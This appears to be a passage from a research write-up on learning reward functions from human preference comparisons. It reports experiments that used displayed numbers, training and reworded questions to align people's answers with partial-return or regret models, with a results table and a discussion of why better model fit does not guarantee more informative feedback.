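The fifth added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The decision-making question again targeted regret. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", targeted a model that adds the points in a clip to any change in how many more points the van can expect. Under this model, a lucky outcome counts in a clip's favor.

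The table shows how often people chose the clip that a noiseless version of the model favours.

| Intervention | Model | People, influenced / control | Control group | Influenced group | Did the inferred reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | No |
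| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |
| New question, with tunnels | Points plus change in prospects | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Yes |
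| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The last column shows whether rewards inferred from the influenced group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards inferred from the control group's. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

Showing the numbers and training within the same game both worked for both models. Training for partial return also carried over to the new game, but training for regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to do the calculations they had learned. There was also less room for improvement, since the control group already chose the clip with less regret 72.9 per cent of the time.

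Rewording the question significantly increased agreement with the intended model only for partial return in the ordinary game. In the game with tunnels, asking which path to start with didn't significantly increase agreement with the intended model, but it made the answers fit the regret model significantly better. A designer therefore can't assume that a question will have the effect its wording suggests.

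Except in the first experiment, the groups were very small, and the significance tests compared individual answers rather than people. One or two unusual participants could therefore account for part of a difference. The researchers also removed many people who misunderstood the game or preferred a clip with the worst outcome, including 33 of the 60 they recruited for the fourth experiment.

### Regular answers and informative ones

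A feedback model may predict people's answers better because the answers have become more informative, or only because they have become more regular. Suppose training makes the diamond robot's user more careful, so that she names the stone she wants 99% of the time instead of 90%. Her answers are now easier to predict, and after one answer the robot can be 99% confident, instead of 90%, that she wants the stone she named. If training instead made her always pick the stone on the left, her answers would be perfectly predictable, but the robot could learn nothing from them about which stone she wants.

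A subtler version of this appeared in real data from the group trained on partial return. Their agreement with the model rose from 53.7 to 75.5 per cent, yet the rewards inferred from their answers performed poorly. Most of the clips had the same length, so comparing their partial returns gave little information about a constant added to the reward at every step. To test whether the questions were the problem, the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early, with answers calculated from the true reward. The inferred rewards then led to near-optimal driving more often.

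Answers from people trained on *regret* led to better rewards than this group's answers, even when the learning system assumed partial return. The researchers suggest that regret-based answers contain information about which actions are best, and that the system can use this information even with the wrong model. Measuring how well people's answers fit the model is therefore not enough to judge success.

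The inferred reward improved in most of the experiments, which is direct evidence that the answers had become more useful for learning. In the new game, the regret group's inferred reward improved even though its answers fitted the model no better. That improvement could be partly chance, because each group had only ten people.

Training may also replace a person's judgement with a rule she doesn't accept. The researchers asked trained participants how often they agreed that the clip their rule favoured was better, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. During the main test, the trained groups also saw a question that named the quantity, such as which path had the highest score so far, and they answered it by calculating with points they had memorised. A user who wants diamonds but has never assigned points to flattened flowers can't do that calculation,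 and if she could, she could give the designer the numbers.

Rewording the question avoids this difficulty and takes almost no time. The researchers paid trained participants twice as much as those who saw only a new question, because sessions with training took about twice as long.

It may be easier to start with a model that people already follow. In the control group for the training experiment, partial return matched 53.7 per cent of answers and regret matched 68.8 per cent. Switching from partial return to regret therefore gained 15 percentage points without training anyone, and teaching people about regret added fewer than seven more. However, regret needs more computation, so a designer might accept training people in order to use a simpler model.

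The researchers also propose asking people different kinds of questions. In the lottery example, a question about outcomes would reveal the value of winning, and a question about decisions would reveal that buying the ticket was a mistake. A system could learn from both answers if it had a suitable feedback model for each question. The designer would have to write two models, but each would describe a simpler task for the person answering.
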